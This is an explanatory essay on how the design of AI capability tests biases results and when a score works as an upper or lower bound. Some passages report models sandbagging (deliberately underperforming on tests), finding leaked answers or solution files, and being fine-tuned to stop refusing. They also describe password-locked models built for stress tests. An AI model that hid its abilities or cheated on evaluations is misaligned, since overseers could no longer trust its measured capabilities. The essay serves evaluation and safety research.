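# How the design of AI capability tests biases their results, and who gains from upper and lower bounds

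## What a capability test measures, and what its bounds are

A capability evaluation is a test in which an AI model attempts set tasks, with given aids and limits, and receives a score. Developers publish these scores when they release a model. Government institutes run their own evaluations to judge whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, for example, and critics cite the results to argue that a model is weaker or more dangerous than its maker admits. The score depends both on the model and on the testers' choices about how much of the problem to show, which tools to allow, and how many tries to count. Each choice can make the score overstate or understate the capability people want to measure.

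In a hypothetical test, a tester picks ten functions (short blocks of code) from a large program, each with one known security flaw. The model sees one function at a time, has no tools, and gets one try at each. It describes the flaw correctly in six, so it scores 60%. The score is easy to calculate, but it is harder to determine what we can conclude from it about the model.

### The parts of an evaluation

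*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines the parts of a test. A task is one problem with defined inputs and a criterion for success. A trial is one attempt at a task, and testers often run several because a model's output varies from run to run. A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, scores the attempt. Many models now work as agents, which run in a loop, call tools such as a web browser or a command line, and act on the results. The software that provides the loop, the tools and the memory is called the scaffold, or harness. Anthropic notes that anyone who tests an agent is testing the scaffold and the model together.

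Testers also set the number of tries allowed, the token budget (how much text the model may read and write on a task) and the model's access to the internet. They decide whether to leave on the safeguards (the refusals, filters and monitoring that restrict what users get from a released model).

Graders make mistakes too. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, but the grader marked the solution as a failure.

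### Target quantity and bias

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, says testers should write down what they want to measure before they run any tests. They should define a target quantity, meaning the success rate of a specified system on specified tasks with specified resources, because "skill at finding security flaws" is too vague.

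A test result can be precise without measuring what people care about. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) illustrates this with a well-known measure from METR, a group that evaluates AI agents. METR reports the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Readers take this as a measure of ability in software development, but estimating it more exactly does not show whether METR's tasks support that reading. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) makes the more general point that inferring an ability from a score rests on assumptions, which testers ought to spell out.

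For the ten functions, at least two target quantities are plausible. The codebase rate is how often this model, unaided and in one try, would find such a flaw in all of a program's code, which a software company might want to know. The team rate is the share of such flaws that a skilled team could find with the same model, good tools and many tries, which someone worried about criminals might want to know.

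The bias of a test is its average score, over many repetitions, minus the target quantity:

bias = average score − target quantity

"Bias" does not imply bad faith. Suppose the average score on isolated functions is 60%, the codebase rate is 20% and the team rate is 85%. The same test then has a bias of +40 percentage points for the company's question, which is about the codebase rate, and −25 for the question about the team rate.

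### Statistical bounds

Ten functions are not many. With ten others, the model might have caught four or eight. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty: a sound method for 95% intervals produces ranges that contain the true average in 95% of repetitions. The Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions, gives these ranges for a score of 60%:

| Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | about 31% to 83% |
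| 60 of 100 | about 50% to 69% |
| 600 of 1,000 | about 57% to 63% |

The two ends of the interval are statistical bounds. They close in on the average score as the trials add up.

The choice of formula for error bars matters on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that most published error bars rely on the central limit theorem, which treats the average of a large sample as following a bell curve. That works with thousands of questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and the coverage was worse on smaller tests. If a model gets ten out of ten, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width, implying no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval runs from about 72% to 100%.

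The choice of extra trials also matters. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes between accuracy on the questions in a test and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A tester who ran the same ten functions a hundred times each would learn the model's success rate on those ten very precisely, but they would still be a small sample of the flaws that programmers write.

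### Bounds by design

Even testing a million isolated functions, which would shrink the confidence interval around the 60% estimate almost to a point, would only measure the success rate on isolated functions, not the rate in a codebase.

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, separates statistical imprecision, which vanishes as the sample grows, from identification problems, which remain however large the sample is. Missing data creates the simplest identification problem. Suppose 80% of the people in a survey answer a yes-or-no question, and half of them answer yes, which is 40% of the whole sample. The other 20% might all have said yes or all said no, so the true share of yes answers is between 40% and 60%. Surveying ten times as many people at the same response rate would not narrow that range. Narrowing it requires an assumption about the people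 who didn't answer, or better data on them.

Capability tests usually lean on an assumption about direction, for example that a hint can only help. (A hint, here, is any information that a real user or attacker would have had to find alone.) The econometric counterpart is "monotone treatment response", which Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, states formally. Put the treatments in order of intensity, and let *y*(*t*) be a person's outcome under treatment *t*. The assumption is that

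if *t*₁ ≥ *t*₀, then *y*(*t*₁) ≥ *y*(*t*₀)

for everyone. In the plainer words of *Partial Identification of Treatment Effects for Generalizability* (2016), which deals with a school assessment programme, the treatment at least "does no harm".

The model gets the least help when it searches the whole codebase unaided, more when the tester gives it the right function, and the most when a skilled team runs it with tools and repeated tries. Given the right function, it caught six flaws and missed four. If more help never turns a success into a failure, the model would also miss those four in the full codebase, and the team would also catch those six. The codebase rate would then be between zero and 60%, and the team rate between 60% and 100%. Molinari's formula gives the same ranges, and no narrower ones, when all the data come from the middle treatment.

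An upper bound by design is therefore a claim that the bias is not negative, and a lower bound by design is a claim that it is not positive. Neither claim gives the size of the bias. Estimating the size requires a further assumption. For example, assuming that isolating the function doubles the success rate would give a single estimate of 30%. Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" states that an inference becomes less credible as its assumptions become stronger.

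The two kinds of bound also have to be combined. The assumption about direction applies to the average score, and ten trials place that average only between 31% and 83%. The defensible claims are therefore that the codebase rate is at most 83% and the team rate is at least 31%. A test on 1,000 functions with the same success rate would tighten these bounds to 63% and 57%, and testing more functions would barely tighten them further.

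The assumption looks strong for the team in this case, because the team can copy the tester by cutting the program into functions and showing them to the model one by one. But the team would have to sift through false alarms. Most functions in a real program contain no flaw, and the test never measured how often the model reports a flaw in sound code. If the target quantity includes a limit on the team's working hours, the lower bound is much less secure.

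The 60% can't be called an upper or a lower bound if the target is instead how often an ordinary programmer's coding agent, equipped with tools, finds such flaws in a whole codebase in one try. Isolating the functions raised the score relative to that target and withholding the tools lowered it, and we don't know which effect is larger. Calling any score an upper or a lower bound requires naming the target quantity and giving a reason to believe the bias runs in that direction.

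### Elicitation

Elicitation is the effort to get the best performance out of a model. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the usual techniques: better prompts, tools such as a command line, a scaffold, picking the best of several answers, or having several copies of the model criticise one another. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, cites METR's 2024 finding that changing the elicitation affected results on certain agentic tasks far more than changing the model version did.

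Weak elicitation underestimates what a determined user could achieve, but elicitation can also inflate a score. If the tester rewrote the prompt twenty times against the same ten functions and reported the best result, part of the 60% would come from luck and from tailoring the prompt to those functions. The International Network's guide therefore tells testers to tune their prompts on some of the tasks and report results only from others, which they have not looked at. The guide adds that elicitation should reach the level the question calls for, which need not be the maximum. A question about a lone amateur calls for a different level than one about a well-funded criminal group.

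Two influential readings of a capability test's result, as an upper bound and as a lower bound, look incompatible. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that yields an upper bound on how badly particular models will score on some measure of harm in a particular deployment. The developer chooses the measure, builds a proxy task (a test task that stands in for the harmful one), elicits the best performance on it and extrapolates. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating the results of dangerous-capability tests as lower bounds, because an untried prompt or scaffold might draw out more. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise holds that the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst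 harm possible.

The disagreement mostly disappears once each side specifies the quantity it means. Redwood Research means what real attackers could do with a fixed deployment, tested by a red team (people playing the attackers) that is stronger than they are. Its example is 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists. If the contractors fail, the terrorists probably will too. The lower-bound reading concerns what anyone might ever get the model to do. For that quantity, Redwood Research agrees that a developer probably cannot find a stand-in for the whole machine-learning research community.

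### Ability and inclination

A model can also fail a task it is able to do. Researchers distinguish a system's capabilities, or what it can do, from its propensities, or what it "tends" to do (*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, 2026). *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". No one can directly observe whether a model is trying. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system with strong communication skills that may do badly at persuasion tasks because it has little tendency to manipulate.

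Suppose that two of the four misses in the example were refusals, because safety training led the model to treat the request as an attempt at hacking. The model found six flaws in the eight functions it worked on, or 75%. The refusals are real failures for a company that plans to use the released product, so 60% is the right score for that purpose, but it underestimates the model's ability. Redwood Research lists other tendencies with the same effect, including sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test) and imitating how a human would respond when the model has a better method available.

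### When the direction is wrong

Data can sometimes show that an assumption about direction is false. *Causal Effects in Blinded Trials* (2026) assumes that patients on a treatment do at least as well on average as patients in the control group, and notes that a medical trial in which the treated patients do worse would refute this. A tester can similarly check the assumption that a hint helps a model by giving the hint on a random half of the tasks. The assumption is false if the model does clearly worse on that half.

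A hint can easily mislead a model. A tester might add a note to a function suggesting that the model check the input's length, when the flaw is a missing permission check. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) tests the effect of false hints on models that handle both images and text. The model attempts a question without help, then with correct answers to the smaller questions that the main question depends on, then with false answers to them. Comparing the false-answer score with the unaided score shows whether the false information hurt the model's performance or still helped it.

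Isolating a function can also make a flaw harder to find. Some code looks harmless unless the reader knows that another part of the program passes it unchecked input. The model might find more of these flaws when given the whole codebase, in which case 60% is not an upper bound on the codebase rate.

Scaffolds can also lower a model's score. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a comparison in which a newer model seemed much better than an older one at querying databases. The newer model habitually limited the number of rows it requested, which happened to avoid a bug in the scaffold. When an Anthropic engineer fixed the bug, much of the apparent improvement disappeared. A scaffold built around human working habits may also hold a model back. According to Redwood Research, agents on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, ran the scoring program about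 eight times as often as the human participants did. A model forced to copy the humans might well have scored lower.

The lower bound can be wrong too, because it assumes that the six successes are genuine. The International Network's guide warns that some models search for a test's answers online or find solution files left in the test environment, and that some have seen the questions in their training data. If the ten functions came from a public list of old bugs, the model may have reproduced six published descriptions, and a team using it on new code could see a success rate well below 60%.

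## Which bound each kind of claim needs

People usually quote a test score to show that a model can do something, that it can't, or that it has pulled away from its rivals. A bound that supports one of these claims may be useless for another. Let L be a lower bound on the target quantity and U an upper bound, both with an allowance for sampling error. Let T be the threshold success rate at which the claim counts as true. Most conclusions that people draw from capability tests take one of six forms.

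| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| "A can do X" | L at or above T |
| "A cannot do X" | U below T |
| "A is far ahead of B" | A's L well above B's U |
| "B is at least as good as A" | B's L at or above A's U |
| "Ability is growing at this rate" | A bias that stays constant over time |
| "We cannot rule X out" | Only that nobody has brought U below T |

### Claims about one model

"A can do X" is the easiest of the six claims to establish. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a model that completes a task has conclusively shown the ability. This is true when T is very low. A thief who can make a thousand break-in attempts may need a success rate of only 0.1%, and one or two successes in a short test put L above that. A hospital that wants a diagnostic tool to be right 95% of the time needs many more successes.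 Barnett and Thiergart add that security measures must at least guard against what a model has demonstrably done, and then go further by an unknown amount.

The claim "A cannot do X" often appears in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". The target quantity for this claim is the success rate of the best version anyone could ever build from the model, so U has to cover modifications nobody has tried yet. Barnett and Thiergart deny that tests can supply such a U, and the next section covers that dispute.

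The true value lies between L and U, so the model can do X if T is at or below L, and can't if T is above U. If T falls between the two, the question stays open. "We cannot rule X out" is true both when the question is open and when the model can do X. It is even true of a model that nobody has tested, because U is then 100%. The phrase therefore means little until we know how hard somebody tried to lower U.

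Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 shows a developer acting on a claim of this form. The company could not rule out that the model gave people dangerous help with biological weapons, so it released the model under a stricter tier of safeguards. One test measured uplift, meaning how much better people did on a weapons-acquisition exercise with the model than without it. *Primers • Claude 4*, a summary of the results, reports that the control group scored 25% and people using Opus 4 scored 63%, each with a margin of 13 points. The ratio is 2.53, which is below the 2.8 that Anthropic had set as the limit of acceptable risk. But at the extremes of both margins, the uplift could be as low as about 1.3 or as high as 6.3, so U was far above T. Anthropic was right not to claim safety from this result, which would not have supported a claim of danger either.

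### Claims about growth

A claim about growth can be correct even if the scores behind it are heavily biased. If every score in a series is ten points too high, the differences between the scores are still correct. METR's time horizons, the task lengths that models manage half the time, grow exponentially, so their measured doubling time is correct only if the bias multiplies every horizon by the same factor. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that horizons had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. If the true horizons were all half as long as the measured ones, both doubling times would be unchanged.

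In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) checked how much the results depend on METR's estimates of how long people need for each task. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test one possible bias. If METR timed stronger programmers on the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional. The error would then grow as models moved on to harder tasks, and the horizons would be growing faster than measured.

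A bias that changes over time can greatly distort an estimated growth rate. Suppose a measured horizon rises eightfold in a year, doubling every four months. If the test overstated the true horizon by a factor of two at the start of the year and four at the end, the true horizon rose only fourfold, doubling every six months.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that something like this is happening. Naam compares horizons derived from benchmarks with figures on real work at Google and at OpenAI, which published its own in *Research acceleration* (2026). At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-derived horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also reports that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict. If Naam is right, METR's doubling time describes benchmark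 tasks and overstates progress on ordinary research work. However, some of the gap may come from the way Naam obtained the benchmark horizons, which was to convert them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single number combining many benchmarks, instead of taking them directly from METR. Naam's addendum discusses the objection that the index may not be the ideal measure.

Even an unbiased growth rate can be misread. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian estimate that the difficulty of METR's tasks for AI systems barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

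Lower bounds are weak evidence for claims that capabilities are growing. If the best result anyone has got from a model rises from 30% to 50% in a year, the testers may simply have built a better scaffold.

### Easy tests and hard tests

Whether a claim needs an upper or a lower bound depends on its form, and the test's design determines which bound the test can give. Bias and result can combine in four ways.

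| | The model fails | The model succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Test easier than the real task** (score biased upward) | Strong evidence that it lacks the ability | Proves little |
| **Test harder than the real task** (score biased downward) | Proves little | Strong evidence that it has the ability |

A software company might want to know whether a model can repair a certain kind of bug on its own. Suppose it makes the test easier by telling the model which file contains the bug. A model that fails this test would hardly do better if it also had to find the file. But success shows only that the model can repair a bug somebody else has found, and finding it may have been the hard part.

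The company could also make the test harder than the job by not letting the model run the program. If the model fixes the bug just by reading the code, it should do at least as well when it can also run the program and check its work. But if it fails, it may only have needed to see an error message.

A result that proves little can still be evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, weighs a result by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. If 95% of models with the ability and 60% of models without it pass the easy test, a failure is eight times as likely from a model without the ability (40% against 5%), while a pass is only 1.6 times as likely from a model with it. If the pass rates on the hard test are 30% and 2%, a pass is 15 times as likely from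 a model with the ability, while a failure is only 1.4 times as likely from a model without it.

The same arithmetic shows that a test can be made too easy or too hard. In Kaur's example, a red-team campaign draws harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so its failure multiplies the odds that a model is safe by nine. A campaign that succeeds against 90% of both kinds looks just as strong, but its failure does not change the odds.

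Some developers build easy tests on purpose. The post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* quotes a description of certain hacking challenges as "rule-out evaluations", on the grounds that a model would probably have to solve them consistently before it could help meaningfully in cyber operations. A model that fails them is therefore presumed safe in this respect. This reasoning is sound if the skill really is necessary, but weaker if an attacker could do that part of the work and leave the rest to the model.

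### The argument from the harder case

The two strong cells of the table and the bounds in the ten-function example both depend on the assumption that success in the harder case implies success in the easier one, so failure in the easier case implies failure in the harder one. Philosophers and lawyers call this reasoning *a fortiori*.

A biased test can also support a comparison if the bias works against the claim. Suppose someone wants to show that a small model is at least as good as a large one at finding security flaws in whole codebases. The small model finds 55% of the flaws unaided, while the large model is handed each faulty function and finds 50%. The large model would find at most 50% without that help, so the small model is at least as good.

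A test can't show that a small model matches a large one if only the small model gets help. A small model that finds 55% of the flaws in isolated functions might find none in a whole codebase, so its score doesn't show that it equals a large model that found 50% unaided. To support a claim that one model leads, the help should go to the model that is supposed to be behind. If the large model finds 70% unaided and the small one finds only 30% in isolated functions, the large model leads by at least 40 points. Both sides in the dispute over Anthropic's Claude Mythos, discussed later, make claims that depend on which model gets the help.

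The argument works only if the test is harder in every respect that matters, or easier in every such respect, so it doesn't apply to a mixed case such as isolated functions tested without tools. Testers should also be careful about judging difficulty by human standards. Reading ten thousand lines of code without running any of them exhausts people but may hardly slow a model down.

Sampling error is a bigger problem when comparing models than when making a claim about one. Kaur calculates that if a model gives harmful answers 1% of the time, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of seeing no harmful answers below 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a model with a 1% rate and one with a 0.5% rate, a test needs about 3,700 prompts per model.

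### When two ranges overlap

Often neither model has the right handicap. Suppose a buyer wants to compare the share of flaws that models A and B would each find in a whole codebase, in one try with ordinary tools. Nobody has run that test, but there are results from a harder one, on the whole codebase without tools, and an easier one, on isolated functions with tools. Both tests covered thousands of flaws, so sampling error is negligible.

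| | Harder test | Easier test | Range for the buyer's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 75% | 40% to 75% |
| Model B | 25% | 60% | 25% to 60% |

A's score has a lower bound of 40% and an upper bound of 75%, while B's bounds are 25% and 60%. These bounds don't support the claim that A is far ahead of B, which would need A's lower bound to be well above B's upper bound. They also don't support the claim that B is at least as good as A, because B's lower bound would have to reach A's upper bound. The true difference could be anything from a 50-point lead for A to a 20-point lead for B.

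A won both tests by 15 points, so it is reasonable to guess that A is ahead. But this assumes that tools and isolation help the two models about equally, and they might not. B may be poor at searching and depend heavily on having the function picked out for it, in which case A's real lead is much larger than 15 points. Or B may be better than A at using tools in a large codebase, and then the lead could shrink or reverse.

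The buyer's best remedy is to run both models under the conditions that matter. When that costs too much, putting bounds directly on the difference between their scores can help. *Partial Identification of Survival Prediction Performance under Dependent Right Censoring* (2026), a statistics paper about models that predict how long patients will live, shows that subtracting one model's bounds from another's generally gives a needlessly wide range. In the extreme case, two models make identical predictions, so the difference in their accuracy is exactly zero, even though missing data may leave the accuracy of each one uncertain.

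*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) applies the idea to comparing an AI system with human judges. When the judge and the AI disagree, nobody can observe what would have followed from the AI's decision. The paper therefore bounds the difference between their error rates, and the bounds tend to be narrow when the judge and the AI mostly agree. For capability tests, this means running two models on the same tasks and comparing their answers one by one. If the models give the same answer on 90 out of 100 tasks, their overall scores can't differ by more than 10 points, however a grader marks the answers.

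### Bounds or best estimates

Whether a range is too loose to use depends on where the threshold lies. A range of 25% to 60% may be too loose for some buyers, and real ranges can be looser still. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval supports the claim that the model's horizon exceeds half a working day, but it does not settle whether the horizon exceeds a working week. Kaur notes that zero harmful answers to 520 prompts put the harm rate below 0.57% with 95% confidence. That bound is tight enough for a developer who can tolerate one harmful answer in a hundred, but a developer who expects a million such prompts could get as many as 5,700 harmful answers. If the range includes the threshold, the tester should report that the answer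 is unknown until a better test can settle it.

Decision-makers may also want a best estimate, and in some cases they should have one. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The previous leader, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, so Cotra would have learned almost nothing from a lower bound of 5.3 hours for its successor. The estimate of 12 hours was informative, even though Cotra didn't take it literally. In March, Cotra concluded that the forecast was much too conservative. By November, Kinniment and colleagues were reporting horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks, so anyone who had planned around the lower bound would have badly underestimated what models could do.

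Forecasts and budgets need estimates, because errors in either direction do harm. Each estimate should come with its bounds and the assumption about the size of the bias used to produce it. The midpoint of a range is not necessarily the best estimate. In the overlap example, the midpoints put A ahead by 15 points, but only if each model's true rate lies halfway between its two scores, and we have no reason to think it does. Some decisions don't need an estimate. If model A pays for itself once it finds 20% of the flaws, a company can decide to buy it based on the 40% lower bound alone.

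The most serious objection concerns the cost of mistakes. Releasing a dangerous model may do far more harm than delaying a safe one, and a rule that waits for L to reach T before anyone acts would treat the two errors as if they were equally bad. Kaur shows how to build the costs in. Let the cost ratio be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of a needless delay, and let the prior odds be the odds, before the test, that the model is unsafe. A clean result justifies release only if its likelihood ratio, unsafe to safe, is no higher than

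1 / (cost ratio × prior odds)

If clearing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as rejecting a safe one, and the model is equally likely to be either before testing, a clean result must be at least 100 times less likely from an unsafe model than from a safe one to justify clearing it. If an unsafe model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and a safe one to 0.5%, that takes 915 prompts without a harmful answer. If the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, it takes about 92,000.

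When one possible mistake would be worse than the other, the amount of evidence a decision needs therefore changes, and "we cannot rule X out" may be enough on its own to justify acting. It still doesn't show that "A can do X". A government that delays a model because a mistake would be catastrophic can defend the delay by saying that it cannot rule X out, without claiming that the model is dangerous. Who must then pay for the tests that would lower U depends on who has the legal burden of proof.

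## What a failed test can show

The usual evidence for an upper bound is a run of failures. A model attempts a dangerous task several times, fails every time, and its developer concludes that it lacks the ability. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) calls this an inability argument: the system could not do the task even if nobody tried to stop it. A few such arguments need no test. Anyone who knows the design and training data of GPT-2, an early text model, can conclude that it can't process audio. Most inability arguments rest on trials, and the conclusion then follows only if five premises hold:

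1. The testers ran enough trials to make bad luck an unlikely explanation.
2. They got as much out of the model as a real adversary would.
3. The model did not hold back.
4. The test task was no harder than the real one.
5. The conditions of use will stay as they were in the test.

### Enough trials

Suppose a model succeeds with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance that it fails all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which such a run of failures would have only a 5% chance of happening:

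(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With any higher success rate, the model would have succeeded at least once in more than 95% of such tests.

| Failures, with no successes | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 26% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

If a model fails every one of *n* trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is close to 3/*n* once *n* exceeds about 30, so reducing the limit tenfold takes ten times as many trials. Ten failures in ten trials can't rule out a model that succeeds one time in four. Even 299 failures, which put the limit at 1%, may be too few if an attacker can keep trying, since a model with a 1% success rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent attempts.

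The formula also assumes that trials are independent. Testers often write prompts in families, each made up of rewordings of one idea, and a model that fails on one rewording will probably fail on the next. Kaur applies a standard correction, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of a family and *ρ* is the correlation within it. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 299 prompts are equivalent to roughly 157 independent ones, and the upper limit nearly doubles. If an expert sends a hundred probes and adjusts each one based on the last reply, Kaur counts them as one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed.

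*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a 2026 paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi for the machine-learning conference ICML, turns this reasoning into a formal test. The tester chooses a success rate that would matter for safety, counts the successes in a number of independent trials, and checks whether the results are strong enough evidence that the true rate is lower. To conclude that the rate is below 1%, the tester needs 299 trials with no successes, or 473 with one. In a sequential version, the tester checks the evidence as it comes in and stops once it is strong enough, which saves up to 40% of the trials on average when the ability is absent.

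Testing many abilities at once requires more attempts. If a model sits exactly at the danger threshold on ten abilities, and the developer tests each at 95% confidence, the chance of wrongly clearing at least one is about 40%. The simplest correction divides the permitted 5% error among the ten tests, so each needs 528 failed attempts with no successes instead of 299. When Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data, they found that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities had too little statistical power for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

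### A trial that found no significant effect

Small samples cause the same problem in experiments with people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading AI models of mid-2025 without their safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, they worked alone on laboratory tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

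Four of the 77 people with AI help completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result is consistent with AI help being useless or slightly harmful, but also with it raising a success rate of 6.6% to about 17%, at the upper end of the interval.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a 2.1-fold increase. That increase lies inside the interval, so the trial did not rule out the relative effect it was designed to detect. Far fewer people finished than anyone had expected, which left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

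The other results lean towards a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pools all the tasks. It estimates a 1.42-fold increase on a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper ends of the two ranges match by chance.) This is decent evidence against a fivefold increase for novices like these using those models, but it doesn't rule out a doubling.

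### As much effort as an adversary

However many trials testers run, the result applies only to the model as they prompted and equipped it. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations therefore cannot set upper bounds on capabilities. Testers have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited a model's best performance, and further training or an untried way of using the model might turn failure into success. In their main example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the memory flaws in a benchmark, but with a different scaffold the same model later exploited 71% in one attempt and 100% in several. They add that models can learn from material in their prompts, so a model that falls a little short on each part of a dangerous task might learn what it lacks while working on it.

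In a post for Redwood Research, Joshua Clymer answers this kind of objection by bounding only what particular attackers could do with a fixed deployment. His red team of contractors stands in for lone terrorists. When somebody publishes a better scaffold, the red team can read about it too, so it keeps its advantage over a lone terrorist. The developer repeats the evaluation as methods improve. If the results get worse, the developer can respond as long as the model stays on secure servers.

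Barnett and Thiergart concede much of this. They accept that evaluations could in principle assess the risk of misuse if the evaluators are better than the attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities, and that access to fine-tuning or to a version without safety training might give them that advantage. But they think it extremely likely that current evaluations miss important threats or draw out too little of a model's ability, and they note that a hostile state may match the evaluators' skills and could also steal the model.

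For misuse, the dispute is therefore about whether a particular red team is stronger than a particular attacker, which people can investigate case by case. Clymer is right that a failed test can set an upper bound relative to a named adversary. But a test report gives little reason to believe in any bound if it names no adversary or describes only a few days of prompting by two researchers.

Kaur suggests checking the testers with a positive control, by running the same procedure on a reference model known to have the ability. If the procedure draws out the ability in only a third of attempts on the reference model, its failure on another model is much weaker evidence that the ability is absent than one would assume from the number of prompts. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them.

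The disagreement is harder to settle when the danger is an AI system acting against its developer's wishes. A human attacker can use only the abilities that humans manage to elicit, but a system acting on its own might use abilities that no tester has found. Clymer again proposes a substitute, a model that behaves as badly as the untrusted one plausibly might once deployed. To build it, the developer needs a way to recover abilities that the untrusted model does not show in tests.

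### Refusals and worst-case fine-tuning

Models sometimes fail a test because they refuse to do the task. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this can matter. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights (the numbers that make up a model) anyone can download and alter, Wallace and colleagues tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could by fine-tuning it, which means training a finished model further. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, until it almost never refused, and then trained it on biology tasks with a web browser and on hacking contests. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

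The released model scored zero on a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%, so the zero greatly understated what the model could do.

Fine-tuning did little for hacking. The released model had never refused hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and fine-tuning improved its results on professional-level contests by less than the margin of error. Overall, the fine-tuned model performed worse than o3, an older OpenAI model, although the two were about level on a group of outside biology tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level that its policy associates with a significant increase in the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded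 that even the fine-tuned gpt-oss did not reach that level.

The comparison with o3 favors gpt-oss, because only gpt-oss received the extra training. If OpenAI had fine-tuned both, o3 would probably have led by more. The claim that no attacker could bring gpt-oss up to the "High" level is less secure. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they may not have reached the model's maximum. Their training sets were small, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and their scaffolds were basic. They also didn't put back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Their result is good evidence about attackers who could do no better on these points, and those are probably most of the people who would try.

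### Sandbagging

A refusal is easy to see in a transcript, but a sandbagging model appears to try and does badly. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that this underperformance is strategic, unlike ordinary failure.

To study how tests can miss abilities a model has, researchers build models that underperform by design. In 2024 Greenblatt and colleagues described stress tests with password-locked models, which do badly at a task unless the prompt contains a password. The experimenters can use the password to measure the model's real ability, then see how much of it a tester without the password recovers.

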